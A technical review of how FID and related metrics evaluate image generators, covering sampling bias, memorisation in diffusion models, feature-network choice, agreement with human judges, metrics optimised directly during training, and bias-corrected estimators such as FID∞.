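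The gap can also fail to reveal obvious copying. If 500 of a model's 50,000 CIFAR-10 images were exact duplicates of randomly chosen training images, its expected gap would rise by only about 0.01.

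## Experiments on models that memorise

When a model copies its whole training set, its train-test gap should grow by 2c/N. This increase is too small to notice with a million training images, but it is about 24 points with 2,000 CIFAR-10 images. Researchers can test this prediction because diffusion models copy small training sets when trained for long enough.

### Diffusion models trained until they copied

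Marion and Wu trained diffusion models on the first 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384 training images of CIFAR-10. These sizes were a compromise, because a model trained on very few images copies them without ever making good new ones, while a model trained on a large collection normally finishes training long before it starts copying. The training time before copying begins grows in proportion to the number of images.

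They tracked each model's denoising loss, memorisation score, FID and sliced Wasserstein distance. The denoising loss measures how badly the network does at its training task, which is to remove noise added to real images. The memorisation score is the share of generated images whose features, taken from a network built to detect copies, have a cosine similarity above 0.6 to those of some training image. The sliced Wasserstein distance, like APEX, compares features along one direction at a time. For the loss and both distances, they used the training images and a fixed set of 5,120 test images.

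Marion and Wu had predicted that the FID to the training set and the FID to the test set would both fall while the model learned and rise once it began to copy. In a representative run on 2,048 images, the test loss separated from the training loss, as they expected, and the memorisation score climbed. But the two FIDs were nearly the same throughout, and both fell, rose and fell again. Marion and Wu conclude that the train-test gap is uninformative about what a diffusion model generates.

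### What the sample sizes do to the comparison

Their triangle-inequality explanation needs the training and test sets to be close together, but at these sample sizes they are not. With the c of 24,400 from Hao Chen's small CIFAR-10 samples, the split baseline between 2,048 training images and 5,120 test images is

24,400 × (1/2,048 + 1/5,120) ≈ 16.7

A model that scores 50 against the training set could then score anything from 9 to 124 against the test set. That range assumes that both comparisons use the same generated images, but Marion and Wu generated as many images as each reference set holds. They used 2,048 generated images for the training score and 5,120 for the test score.

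This mismatch matters more than the inequality. A perfect generator should score 2c/2,048 = 23.8 against the training set and 2c/5,120 = 9.5 against the test set, so it would look much worse on the training images. A model that outputs random training images should score 11.9 against the training set and 21.4 against the test set. The same arithmetic gives these expected gaps for the four training sets:

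| Training images | Gap without copying | Gap with complete copying | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | −14.3 | 9.5 | 23.8 |
| 4,096 | −2.4 | 9.5 | 11.9 |
| 8,192 | 3.6 | 9.5 | 6.0 |
| 16,384 | 6.6 | 9.5 | 3.0 |

With 2,048 training images, the expected gap crosses zero when the model copies about 60% of its output. A coincidence of sample sizes could therefore explain near-equal scores at one point in a run, but not throughout a run in which copying should have moved the gap by as much as 24 points.

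Several explanations could reconcile the arithmetic with the result. Marion and Wu plot their scores without listing them, and a difference of 10 points is easy to overlook on a graph that also covers the earliest, very poor versions of a model. The model may have copied only part of its output. It may also have matched the training set's mean and covariance before it copied any image, in which case copying would have changed the gap much less. Checking these explanations would require the scores themselves and a measured split baseline.

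The sliced distance also barely differed between the training and test sets. It used 2,000 generated images for both comparisons, so the number of generated images can't explain this result. But most of the FID's sampling bias comes from errors in the covariances between different directions. The sliced distance compares one direction at a time and does not add up those errors, so we should expect it to depend very little on which sample a model has copied.

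A cleaner experiment would generate one set of 2,048 images and compare it with the 2,048 training images and with 2,048 test images. The expected gap would be zero for a perfect generator and 23.8 for a complete copier. Marion and Wu's experiment is good evidence that someone watching the usual two curves will not notice copying, but weaker evidence that the gap contains no information about copying.

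The second fall in the two FIDs may be due to copying. Perfect copies would score about 12 against the training set and 21 against the test set, so a model whose scores are higher than these can improve both by copying. Marion and Wu leave the rise and second fall as an open question, and they saw no such pattern in similar experiments on ImageNet. They compare the best fidelity of different models using only the period before copying begins.

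### Overfitting in the loss but not in the output

The denoising loss registered a difference that the FID did not, but a model can overfit its training task without producing copies. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Diffusion Models Generalize but Not in the Way You Might Think*, studied this with published diffusion models for ImageNet, and with both published and retrained ones for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They added noise of strength σ to real images, let the network restore each one in a single step, and measured the average squared error E. Their relative generalisation gap is

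G(σ) = (E_val − E_train) / E_train

where the two errors come from validation and training images. Every model they tested had a substantial gap. It was largest at intermediate noise levels, and it grew with longer training, larger models and smaller datasets. Eventually the validation error rose while the training error kept falling, which is overfitting in the ordinary sense.

They then turned this error into a Fréchet distance one step at a time. The pattern stayed the same when they measured the error between features instead of pixels, and when they replaced the average error with the Fréchet distance between the restored images and the originals, computed on DINOv2 features. The pattern disappeared only when they replaced the restored images with samples generated from pure noise. The gap then levelled off or even shrank as training continued.

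The Fréchet formula can therefore detect overfitting. To find out what had changed, Kaiser and Kollmann started the generation from pure noise, stopped it at an intermediate noise level and finished it in one step. The gap stayed small. Its size depends on the noisy image that the network receives. In training, the network receives real images with noise added, and it has overfitted to the regions around them. During generation, it reaches the same noise level by a path that seldom passes through those regions.

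So a small FID gap may be correct for a model whose loss shows overfitting. This defence of FID does not apply to Marion and Wu's result, because their models did produce copies.

The gap measured on finished samples also changed for reasons that had little to do with overfitting. Guidance, which steers generation with a second, usually weaker model, widened this gap but hardly changed the gap in denoising error. The CIFAR models and some of the smallest ImageNet models scored better on the validation images than on their training images. Kaiser and Kollmann suspect that the features of the generated images happened to lie closer to the validation set.

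### A measured baseline for ImageNet

Kaiser and Kollmann took more care with sample sizes than most. For ImageNet, they drew 15 random subsets of 50,000 training images with the same mix of categories as the 50,000 validation images, scored 50,000 generated images against each subset, and averaged the results. They also scored real images against real images as a baseline, but the table with these scores is in the first version of their paper and not in the revised one.

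| Images | Two training subsets | Training subset and validation set | Lowest score of a generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 64 pixels | 1.26 | 1.70 | above 2.8 |
| ImageNet, 512 pixels | 1.26 | 2.67 | above 2.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | not measured | 3.15 | above 3.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | not measured | 3.58 | above 4.5 |

The CIFAR-10 value is the often-quoted 3.15, which fits a comparison of the full splits.

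Sampling bias, estimated with a c measured on generated images, accounted for only part of the baseline, and the ImageNet values help to explain the rest. Two random subsets of real training photographs have an FID of 1.26, which implies a c of about 31,500, or slightly more if we allow for the few photographs that the subsets share. That is close to the value for generated images, so the validation photographs do differ from the training photographs in content or processing.

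That difference depends on the image resolution. At 64 pixels the validation set scores 0.44 higher than another training subset, and at 512 pixels it scores 1.41 higher. Larger images may reveal more of a real difference between the splits, or image preparation may have created part of the difference. At both resolutions, the difference is many times the 0.05 change in the gap that complete copying would cause on ImageNet.

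Kaiser and Kollmann argue that such mismatches cannot account for the gaps they found, because generated images score far higher than the baselines. With DINOv2 features at 64 pixels, two training subsets score 13.5, the validation set scores 20.6 and the best generator scores more than 52. But because the distance is squared, a mismatch of about 7 could shift the gap by up to 33 points in either direction for a generator that scores 39 against the training photographs. A shift of a tenth of that size is plausible, and Kaiser and Kollmann rely on the same effect to explain the negative gaps.

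### When the FID to a test set rises

The test score alone does not reliably reveal memorisation. It can get worse once a model overfits, as many researchers would expect, but copying worsens it only under a fairly strict condition. The model's population distance before copying must be smaller than c/N, the distance of a complete copier. If it was larger, copying improves the test score.

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, measured a case where the condition probably failed. They trained diffusion models on between 128 and 32,768 CelebA faces, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels and converted to greyscale. At each of 40 points during training, they generated 10,000 images and compared them with five separate test sets of 10,000 images each. They counted a generated image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of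 its distance to the second nearest.

The test FID reached its lowest level after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set, and then stayed flat. Copying began much later, after about 300 steps per training image. At 190,000 steps, the model trained on 1,024 faces had a test FID of 35.1 and produced no copies. By 1.62 million steps, 47.2% of its output was copied.

If these faces have a c of about 14,500, like larger colour faces, sampling bias accounts for about 3 of the 35.1 points, leaving a distance of about 32. A generator that returned random images from the 1,024 training faces would then be only 14 away from the true distribution and have a test FID of about 17, so complete, sharp copying would have halved this model's score. Copying would leave the score unchanged only if c were about 30,000, and small greyscale faces are unlikely to vary that much.

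Bonnaire and colleagues also ran an experiment in which copying clearly harmed the models. They drew lists of eight numbers from two Gaussian clusters and trained small networks on 256 to 4,096 of them. Because they knew the true distribution, they could estimate the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when they are the same. The divergence fell almost to zero, stayed there, and rose again as the networks began to copy. The networks had come very close to the true distribution before they copied anything, so copying could only move them away from it.

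The same condition explains why small training sets matter. On CIFAR-10, c/N is about 24 for 1,024 images, 12 for 2,048 and 0.5 for the full training set of 50,000. If a model trained on 2,048 images came within 5 points of the true distribution, copying them all would raise its FID by about 7 points, which would be easy to notice. For a model trained on all 50,000, copying could raise FID by at most half a point, and most models' scores would not rise at all because they are already more than half a point from the true distribution.

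Test FID rises during training in some image models. In Marion and Wu's run on 2,048 images, it rose for a while and then fell again, and they point out a similar bump in Bonnaire and colleagues' curve for 1,024 faces. But the FID to the training set also rose in Marion and Wu's run, so the model was making worse images at that stage. Kaiser and Kollmann's reconstructions are a better example of overfitting. With longer training, their Fréchet distance improved for training images but eventually worsened for validation images, as a classifier's error does when it overfits.

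For a model trained on a few thousand images, a rise of several points in the test FID is therefore a good reason to stop training, whether or not the model has begun to copy. A flat or falling test FID does not show that the model is generating anything new.

### Models trained on different images

A more sensitive method compares two models trained on different samples from the same source. If both have learned only the general features of the source, they should behave alike. In *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026) trained 15 models, each on its own set of 1,024 greyscale faces, with nearly the same set-up as Bonnaire and colleagues. They started pairs of models from the same random noise and measured the cosine distance between the resulting images.

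Early in training, the two images grew more alike, until models trained on no photographs in common produced nearly identical faces. The images then started to become less alike well before the test loss reached its minimum, while the models were still improving by the usual standard. Near that minimum, some faces had features that closely resembled the nearest face in the model's own training set, but the average share of images that met the one-third criterion for copying never exceeded 0.1%.

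The networks' response to noisy images changed in the same way. At first, the outputs of two networks differed as much on photographs that one of them had trained on as on photographs that neither had seen. Once the drift began, the size of this difference depended on the kind of photograph.

To rule out an effect specific to face images, Garnier-Brun and colleagues repeated the study with sequences of symbols produced by known rules, for which they could calculate the ideal answer. Generated sequences became too similar to training sequences before the test loss reached its minimum. At the minimum, the model was more likely to restore a partly scrambled sequence correctly if the sequence came from the training set. They attribute this to the order in which a network learns. It first learns broad structure, which it could learn from almost any training set, and then approximates finer structure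 from the particular examples in its own.

They did not compute FIDs, so we don't know whether the train-test gap would have shown the drift. But the result makes one explanation of Marion and Wu's curves more plausible. If a model picks up peculiarities of its training set long before it starts copying, its gap may change before a copy detector finds anything.

The method requires training at least two models from scratch on separate data, so it is expensive for large models and cannot be used to judge a single model that someone else has released.

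### Scores that penalise copying

Other researchers have tried to build a score that a copier cannot win. Gulrajani and colleagues, whose memorised CIFAR-10 images beat a GAN on FID, proposed training a new network, the critic, to tell generated images from real ones. The better the critic does, the worse the generator's score. They scored the same GAN and the same memorised images in this way, again with lower values better:

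| | GAN | Memorised training set |
|---|---|---|
| FID to training set | 38.6 | 0.51 |
| FID to test set | 38.6 | 5.63 |
| Critic's distance to training set | 12.8 | 0.00017 |
| Critic's distance to test set | 12.9 | 14.7 |

On the test set, the critic ranks the GAN first. The train-test gap is also much larger for the memorised images (14.7) than for the GAN (0.1). A critic can process around ten million images during training, enough to learn to recognise 50,000 repeated images. Computing FID from 50,000 images does not involve this repeated exposure.

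The critic may favour GANs over other generators because a GAN trains against a very similar network, as Gulrajani and colleagues acknowledge. The result also depends on the critic's size, since a larger network can memorise more images. Ranking the GAN above perfect copies is debatable here, because its images were far from realistic by FID and the preference depends on how much one values novelty.

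*Feature Likelihood Divergence* (Jiralerspong, Bose and colleagues, 2023) introduces a score, FLD, that penalises copies without training a critic. It places a Gaussian around the feature vector of every generated image and adjusts each width to make the training images as probable as possible. The score depends on how probable the test images are under the resulting mixture.

If a generated image is an exact copy of a training image, its Gaussian is centred on that image, and narrowing the Gaussian raises the density there. The fitting procedure therefore shrinks the Gaussian almost to a point, so that it covers no test images. With one feature and a test image at a distance of 1, a Gaussian of width 1 gives a density of 0.24, while one of width 0.1 gives less than 10⁻²¹. A model that only copies training images therefore gets a terrible score on the test set, however realistic its images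 are.

In experiments by Jiralerspong and colleagues, FLD identified cases of overfitting that earlier measures missed, while broadly matching FID on which generators were good. FLD should be less sensitive to occasional copying. If a tenth of the generated images are copies and the rest are sound, the copies add almost nothing to the density at a typical test image, which falls by about a tenth. A slightly worse generator could cause the same drop.

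Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Generalization in Diffusion Distillation via Probability Flow Distance*, avoided the problem of an unknown true distribution by using a diffusion model as the data source. They trained this teacher model on CIFAR-10, then trained student models on between 64 and 65,536 images it generated. The teacher's output is the true distribution in this experiment, so they could draw as many samples from it as they liked.

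Their measure, the Probability Flow Distance (PFD), gives both models the same noise and compares the resulting images:

PFD = √(E ‖Ψ(Φ₁(z)) − Ψ(Φ₂(z))‖²)

Here z is random noise, Φ₁ and Φ₂ are the procedures the two models use to turn noise into an image, Ψ extracts features, and E is an average, in practice over 10,000 draws of noise. The procedures must be deterministic, so that each z gives one image. PFD can measure how far a student is from the teacher and from a model that only returns its training images.

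As the number of training images grew from 1,024 to 65,536, the students' images looked more like the teacher's and PFD fell steadily. FID, FD-DINOv2 and the training and test losses did not consistently follow this improvement. PFD also detected overfitting during training. A student trained on 4,096 images came closest to the teacher early on and then moved away, and its images were closer to the teacher's after 85 passes through the data than after 500.

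Zhang and colleagues attribute the FID's failure to its Gaussian assumption. A trade-off between copying and image quality is at least as likely a cause. A student model that copies its 1,024 training images produces clean pictures, but they have the sampling error of a small set. A student trained on more images has to generate new ones and makes mistakes, so its FID can stay level while it learns to generalise.

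The comparison also suits PFD unusually well. Zhang and colleagues judged the improvement by looking at images that teacher and student had made from the same noise, and PFD compares those same pairs. FID ignores which image came from which noise. The experiment is good evidence that FID can miss a large change in how a model generalises, but it is not an independent test of which measure is better. PFD also cannot measure how far a model is from real photographs, because nobody knows the procedure that would turn noise into a fresh sample of them.

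## What Inception-v3 features register and what they miss

FID can rank two generators wrongly because of the distance it uses or because its Inception-v3 features may not encode what people notice. Sampling bias and the failure to detect copying come from the distance, so they remain even with different features. The disagreement between FID and human judges comes mostly from the features.

### Which parts of an image affect FID

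The features used for FID are one linear layer away from Inception-v3's ImageNet category scores, and training did not push the network to keep details that don't help classify images. To map which parts of an image affect FID most, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues computed the mean and covariance of the features of 49,999 generated images, added one more image, and measured how sensitive FID was to each cell of that image's 8 by 8 feature maps.

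For generated faces, the most influential regions usually lay outside the face. ImageNet has no category for people or faces, so the network responds to seat belts, bow ties and graduation caps instead. The influential region was usually where the network's top category would appear. For generated cats, the influential regions made more sense because ImageNet has several categories of cat, although background objects still had some influence.

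FID is also very sensitive to the mix of categories, even when every image is real. Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Fault in Our Metrics*, assembled sets of 50,000 ImageNet training photographs and varied only how many came from each category. With equal numbers, the FID to the full training set was 0.76. Doubling the combined share of 100 categories from 10% to 20% raised it to 1.32, and leaving out half of the categories raised it to 7.80. A good generator should reproduce the mix, but few viewers would notice the doubling, which raises FID by as much as the gap between many published models.

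### Lowering FID without better images

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used this sensitivity to lower FID without changing the generator. They sorted StyleGAN2's images by most likely ImageNet category, then discarded images until the category counts matched those of the real images. FID fell by 8% to 11% on five datasets. A Fréchet distance computed on features from CLIP, which learned from captions instead of ImageNet labels, fell by at most about 2%.

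They then generated 250,000 candidate images, gave each one a weight, and adjusted the weights to minimise the FID. They drew 50,000 of these images with probabilities proportional to the weights.

| Images | FID, random choice | FID, weighted choice | Change in FID | Change in CLIP-based distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFHQ faces | 5.30 | 1.78 | −66% | −4% |
| LSUN cats | 8.25 | 3.05 | −63% | −11% |
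| LSUN cars | 5.65 | 2.11 | −63% | −5% |
| LSUN places | 12.96 | 3.59 | −72% | −11% |
| AFHQ dogs | 10.25 | 5.92 | −42% | −5% |

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues saw no clear improvement in the chosen images, although a 60% reduction in FID would normally count as a breakthrough. Images with high weights had visible flaws about as often as images with low weights.

Sampling error cannot explain a drop of this size. The weights could have matched the real sample's random errors as well as its true statistics, but using the c of 14,900 estimated earlier for generated faces, this would account for at most about 0.3 of the 3.5 points. The Gaussian fit does not explain the drop either, because KID improved just as dramatically on the same chosen images.

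Matching only the few most likely categories of each image produced most of the reduction in FID, while matching the same number from the middle of the network's ranking had much less effect. FID therefore depends heavily on which ImageNet objects the network detects together, even in a dataset of faces.

Projected FastGAN, a GAN whose discriminator uses features pre-trained on ImageNet, reached about the same FID as StyleGAN2 on faces, but its faces were more often distorted. Participants in an earlier study had also preferred StyleGAN2, which scored better on the CLIP-based distance too. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues suspect that the pre-trained network unintentionally led the generator to reproduce features that improve FID.

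They still consider FID reliable for spotting failed training runs and following one model's progress. They also trust it to compare settings of the same model, partly on the advice of people who had trained more than 10,000 generators. The risk is greatest when two models differ in architecture or training method, as models in published rankings usually do.

### Human judgements of 41 generators

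*Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) is the largest test of FID against human judgement. Stein and colleagues produced 100,000 images from each of 41 generators trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet, FFHQ or LSUN bedrooms. More than 1,000 paid participants judged single images, either generated or from the training data, as real or fake. From the 207,000 answers, Stein and colleagues calculated each generator's human error rate, which is the share of wrong answers. The rate is higher for generators whose images are more realistic.

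Diffusion models had the highest error rates on every dataset except FFHQ, where they were level with GANs, yet FID often ranked the GANs higher. Stein and colleagues counted a correlation as strong if it was statistically significant and at least 0.5. By that definition, no common measure based on Inception-v3 correlated strongly with the error rate outside CIFAR-10, even on ImageNet, the dataset Inception-v3 was trained on.

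Each of the other three datasets has only 8 to 11 generators, so a correlation must exceed about 0.6 or 0.7 to be significant, and a moderate relationship could have gone undetected. The comparison between feature networks is stronger evidence because it uses the same generators and the same human answers. Fréchet distances on features from DINOv2, from the largest CLIP network tested, and from a network trained to fill in hidden parts of images matched the human answers far better than FID did.

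The choice of distance mattered much less. Within any one feature space, the Fréchet distance, a version corrected for sampling bias, and the kernel distance used in KID ranked the generators almost identically. A classifier with a newer architecture, trained on a larger version of ImageNet with more categories, still concentrated on single objects, much as Inception-v3 did.

Stein and colleagues recommend ViT-L/14, a large version of DINOv2, partly because its sensitivity maps cover both the main objects and the overall structure of an image. They chose it after comparing several networks on the same human data, which may make it look slightly better than it is. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues had used a smaller CLIP network and SwAV to check whether their chosen images were better, but Stein and colleagues found that both networks agree poorly with people. A small change in those distances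 therefore doesn't prove that the images stayed the same, although visual inspection supports that conclusion.

Stein and colleagues tested whether FID disagreed with people because it penalised realistic models for producing too little variety, which human error rates do not measure. They measured variety within each ImageNet category. GigaGAN, a large GAN, matched the variety of the training data less closely than most diffusion models did, yet its FID was better. They also found no sign that people mistook unusual real photographs for fakes.

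FD-DINOv2 is somewhat sensitive to variety. When Stein and colleagues strengthened the guidance of DiT, a diffusion model, people found its images more realistic, but the variety within categories fell and its FD-DINOv2 score got worse. The score was still very good, so FD-DINOv2 seems to give more weight to realism than to variety.

### Copies among the generated images

A model that copies photographs would fool people easily, so Stein and colleagues also searched all 41 sets of images for copies. They measured pixel distances to the training images and adjusted for how close together images in that part of the dataset normally are. They found exact copies from most CIFAR-10 generators, but no conclusive case on the other three datasets. Some ImageNet and bedroom images closely reconstructed a training image without matching its pixels, but these made up less than 0.5% of the DiT model's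 output.

The best FD-DINOv2 scores on ImageNet therefore do not seem to come from copying whole photographs. The search was not designed to find images that combine pieces of several photographs, so it does not rule out that kind of copying.

Stein and colleagues also tested three automatic measures of memorisation. All three responded to a series of increasingly faithful reconstructions of the training set, but none reliably tracked the share of copies from real CIFAR-10 generators. For two of the measures, the researchers replaced the training set with test images, which the models could not have copied, and the results hardly changed. Those two measures therefore mainly reflected something other than copying, probably image quality and lack of variety. The third measure counts suspiciously narrow Gaussians in the likelihood-based score of Jiralerspong and colleagues, and its failure is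 not a direct test of the score itself. Stein and colleagues recommend searching for copies directly, although this takes work and careful tuning.

### Evidence from 2026

Newer generators show the same disagreement between feature spaces. In the benchmark by Vashist and colleagues, StyleGAN-XL and DiT have similar FIDs (2.09 and 1.92) but very different FD-DINOv2 scores (318 and 109). RAR-XL, an autoregressive model, has a better FID than either, at 1.19, but its FD-DINOv2 of 263 is worse than DiT's. Yang and colleagues also found that generators trained on newer features can produce better-looking images while scoring worse on FID.

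Vashist and colleagues agree that DINOv2 features are an improvement but argue that changing the features is not enough. They propose the Chamfer distance, which averages the distance from each generated image to the nearest real one and, separately, from each real image to the nearest generated one. Priming-L, a one-step generator, has a better FD-DINOv2 score than DiT (88 against 109), but DiT has the better Chamfer distance in both directions.

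This example does not settle which measure is right, because it uses the Chamfer distance as the standard and includes no human ratings of the two models. One of the two Chamfer differences is also tiny (54.09 against 53.91). Reporting realism and coverage separately is useful, but the Chamfer distance does not penalise copying either. A generator that returned the reference photographs would get a perfect score of zero in both directions.

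Jia, Luo and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions*. Networks trained to recognise objects learn to ignore texture, sharpness and other aspects of appearance that people care about. Most also compress an image into one vector by averaging over positions, which hides small local faults. Jia and colleagues argue that CLIP and DINOv2 share these weaknesses, and they instead compare images using short sequences of codes from a network trained to reconstruct images. Their measures agreed best with human ratings on four collections of generated images, one of which covers 62 visual forms, from photographs to scientific diagrams.

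The averaging argument applies more directly to Inception-v3 than to DINOv2. Vashist and colleagues, for example, take DINOv2's features from a learned summary vector, which need not be a simple average. A code sequence also loses information whenever it cannot reproduce the image exactly. The results of Jia and colleagues give good reason to doubt that DINOv2 suits every kind of picture, but they do not contradict its agreement with people on the photographs that Stein and colleagues tested.

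### Sampling bias as a share of the score

At 50,000 images, Chen and colleagues measured a plug-in error of 6.94 for DINOv2 and 0.63 for Inception-v3. The DINOv2 error is eleven times as large, but the two feature spaces have different scales. Multiplying all of a network's features by ten would make every distance and every bias a hundred times as large without changing any comparison between models. To compare feature spaces, we need to divide the bias by the score.

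The table does this for five of their seven generators. The share is the average error divided by the sum of that error and the bias-corrected distance.

| Generator, image width | Corrected Inception distance | Share of bias in FID | Corrected DINOv2 distance | Share of bias in FD-DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN-XL, 512 | 1.75 | 26% | 211.0 | 3% |
| VAR-d36, 512 | 1.96 | 24% | 53.3 | 12% |
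| VAR-d30, 256 | 1.13 | 36% | 65.3 | 10% |
| DDO/EDM2-L, 512 | 0.64 | 50% | 39.9 | 15% |
| DDO/EDM2-S, 64 | 0.33 | 65% | 63.4 | 10% |

Dividing the same errors by StyleGAN-XL's scores in the benchmark by Vashist and colleagues gives similar shares, about 30% for FID and 2% for FD-DINOv2. This calculation is rougher because the benchmark uses 100,000 images and a larger DINOv2 network. With CLIP features, the share is between 1% and 6% for all seven generators.

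Sampling bias changes a ranking only if it differs between models by more than their true distances do. StyleGAN-XL and VAR-d36 differ by 0.21 in Inception distance, about five times the typical difference in bias between two generators. In DINOv2 distance they differ by 158, more than 400 times the typical difference. Sampling error is therefore unlikely to have decided either ranking. Yet StyleGAN-XL is slightly better by Inception-v3 and four times worse by DINOv2, so for these two models the choice of features matters far more than sampling bias.

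DINOv2's advantage will shrink as models improve. If D is the population distance, the share of bias is

(c/n) / (D + c/n)

The bias c/n stays almost constant as the distance D falls, so its share of the score approaches 100%. For DINOv2, c is about 347,000. The distance of 13.5 that Kaiser and Kollmann measured between two sets of 50,000 training photographs gives nearly the same value, 338,000. With DINOv2 and 50,000 images, bias makes up 3% of the score when D is 200, 15% when D is 40 and half when D is 7. Keeping the bias to 5% of DDO/EDM2-L's score would require about 165,000 images with DINOv2 and 930,000 with Inception-v3.

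DINOv2 features do not make copying easier to detect through the train-test gap. Copying all of ImageNet should widen the gap by 2c/N, which is about 0.54 for FD-DINOv2 and 0.05 for FID. Relative to DDO/EDM2-L's distance, that is 1.4% with DINOv2 and 8% with Inception-v3. Both the bias and the copying signal scale with c, so features with proportionally less bias also give a proportionally weaker signal. The ImageNet training and validation sets already differ by about 7 points when measured with DINOv2 at 64 pixels, which would easily hide an increase of 0.54.

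### Generators that score below real photographs

Yang and colleagues use the term "metric paradox" for the finding that many recent generators have a lower FID than ImageNet's validation photographs (1.68), even though people can still tell the generated images from real ones. Much of the paradox disappears if we compare these generators with a perfect generator instead of the validation set, which differs from the training set in content or processing.

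Vashist and colleagues provide a way to estimate its score. They compared 50,000 random training photographs with the full training set and obtained an FID of 0.85. Because the photographs were part of the reference set, this should equal

c × (1/50,000 − 1/1,281,167)

so c is about 44,200. Their set with equal numbers from each category scored 0.76, which gives a c of 39,500. These values are higher than the 31,500 implied by Kaiser and Kollmann's measurement, perhaps because the two groups prepared the images differently. Depending on which c is right, 50,000 new images from a perfect generator should score between about 0.65 and 0.92. A model with an FID of 1.2 can therefore beat the validation set and still be measurably worse than perfect.

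Vashist and colleagues instead argue that 0.85 is too good a score for a small subset of the training photographs, and that a low FID is therefore not enough to show that a model has learned the full distribution. Their conclusion is correct, but the low score is not an error, because the random subset is a fair sample of the distribution. Sampling bias accounts for nearly all of the 0.85, as it does for the 4.13 of their 10,000-photograph subset.

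The lowest scores come from generators trained on the Fréchet distance itself. Measuring FID on tens of thousands of images at every training step would take far too much computation, and measuring it on one small batch made the generators worse. Yang and colleagues instead stored the features of up to about 100,000 recently generated images and computed the distance from the whole store, but adjusted the generator only through the newest batch of about 1,000 images. A second version keeps running averages rather than stored features. Both versions need only the mean and covariance of the real features, so this stage of training does not use the photographs themselves.

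With Inception-v3 features, this method gave an FID of 0.72 on ImageNet. It even turned a model that normally builds each image in many steps into a one-step generator, although that model's one-step images had an FID of about 290 before the extra training. Vashist and colleagues later scored several of these models with 100,000 images each:

| Model | Network passes per image | FID | FD-DINOv2 |
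|---|---|---|---|
| pMF-H | 1 | 1.97 | 111.2 |
| pMF-H, trained on Inception distance | 1 | 0.39 | 68.4 |
| pMF-H, trained on the SIM loss | 1 | 0.43 | 35.9 |
| JiT-H | 99 | 1.65 | 79.9 |
| JiT-H, trained on Inception distance | 1 | 0.39 | 124.2 |
| JiT-H, trained on the SIM loss | 1 | 0.43 | 51.9 |

A variant of the same method, labelled SIM, also uses other features. Its models score slightly worse on FID but much better on FD-DINOv2.

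### How a generator reaches 0.39

With 100,000 images, a perfect generator should score

c × (1/100,000 + 1/1,281,167)

which is 0.43 to 0.48 with the constants from Vashist and colleagues' photographs and 0.34 with the lower c of 31,500. A score of 0.39 is therefore about as good as a perfect generator's. But the models are far from perfect in DINOv2 features, where a perfect generator should score only about 4, assuming that the larger network has a similar bias constant. The two models trained on Inception distance score 68 and 124.

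The difference between 0.72 and 0.39 suggests that the score is almost entirely sampling error. If Yang and colleagues used the customary 50,000 images, doubling the sample to 100,000 removed 0.33, which implies a c of 33,000 and a remaining distance of 0.06 from the training statistics. This close fit may be partly luck, since other models' scores changed by different amounts between laboratories. VAR-d30's score, for example, fell from a published 1.73 to 1.63.

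Direct optimisation is the most convincing explanation for these scores. JiT-H's FID fell from 1.65 to 0.39 while its FD-DINOv2 rose from 80 to 124. Some of that rise may come from using 1 network pass instead of 99, but FID does not reflect the decline. The gain can extend beyond Inception-v3's features, since pMF-H's FD-DINOv2 improved from 111 to 68. The two models still have the same FID, although JiT-H's FD-DINOv2 is nearly twice pMF-H's.

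The method also targets the training set's statistics, including their sampling errors, but matching those lowers the score by only c/N, which is 0.02 to 0.03 on ImageNet. That could explain a score slightly below a perfect generator's, but not the fall from 1.97 to 0.39.

Too little variety is an even weaker explanation. Under the Gaussian formula, narrowing the spread by the best amount in each direction would remove at most about half a per cent of the sampling bias, or 0.002 points at 100,000 images. The coverage results do not show a consistent loss of variety either. In DINOv2 features, the average distance from a real photograph to the nearest generated one fell from 53.8 to 52.9 for pMF-H, which indicates better coverage, but rose from 52.7 to 54.5 for JiT-H.

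How researchers sample the images can matter more than either effect. Sampling equal numbers of real photographs from each category lowered the FID from 0.85 to 0.76 because the category proportions no longer varied by chance. A generator tested with equal numbers per category has the same advantage over a random sample of photographs.

Yang and colleagues respond to the paradox with a measure that averages a ratio over six feature spaces. The ratio is the generated images' distance to the training set divided by the validation photographs' distance to it. Their best model scores 1.89, so on average its images are almost twice as far from the training set as the validation photographs are. Using several feature spaces makes it harder for a model to score well by exploiting one network. But a perfect generator's ratio in Inception-v3 features would be between about 0.4 and 0.55, so a model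 can reach 1 while still making errors that these features detect.

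## Corrected estimators and tests for small differences

FID's sampling bias is roughly proportional to 1/n, where n is the sample size. We can therefore compare one generator's scores at several sample sizes to estimate how much of its FID will disappear as the sample grows.

### Extrapolating to an unlimited sample

Chong and Forsyth turned this idea into an estimator called FID∞. They generate 50,000 images, draw 15 subsets of different sizes, and compute the FID of each subset against the same real images. They then fit a straight line to the 15 scores as a function of 1/n, where n is the subset size. The line's value at 1/n = 0, which corresponds to an infinite sample, is the corrected estimate.

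Chen and colleagues give a version with only two points. It splits N generated images into a third and two thirds, computes the FID of each part, and combines them:

FID∞ = 2 × FID(2N/3) − FID(N/3)

The bias is 3c/(2N) for the larger part and 3c/N for the smaller one, so doubling the larger part's bias and subtracting the smaller part's gives zero for any c. For example, suppose a generator's true distance is 0.50, c is 32,000 and N is 50,000. The larger part scores 0.50 + 0.96 = 1.46 and the smaller one 0.50 + 1.92 = 2.42. Doubling the first score and subtracting the second gives 2 × 1.46 − 2.42 = 0.50, the true distance.

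The two-point version is easy to follow but noisy. To leading order, its variance is nine times that of a plain FID on all N images, so its standard deviation is three times as large. Chen and colleagues calculate that reusing one pool for all 15 subsets makes the leading-order variance only about a third larger than that of the plain FID.

The subsets must not contain repeats. If we draw images from the pool with replacement, the pool's own sampling error is present at every subset size, and the line extrapolates to the pool's biased score. With 50,000 images, the full 0.64 of bias would remain. Chong and Forsyth write that they sample with replacement, but Chen and colleagues found that the published code shuffles the pool and takes the first n images, which avoids the problem.

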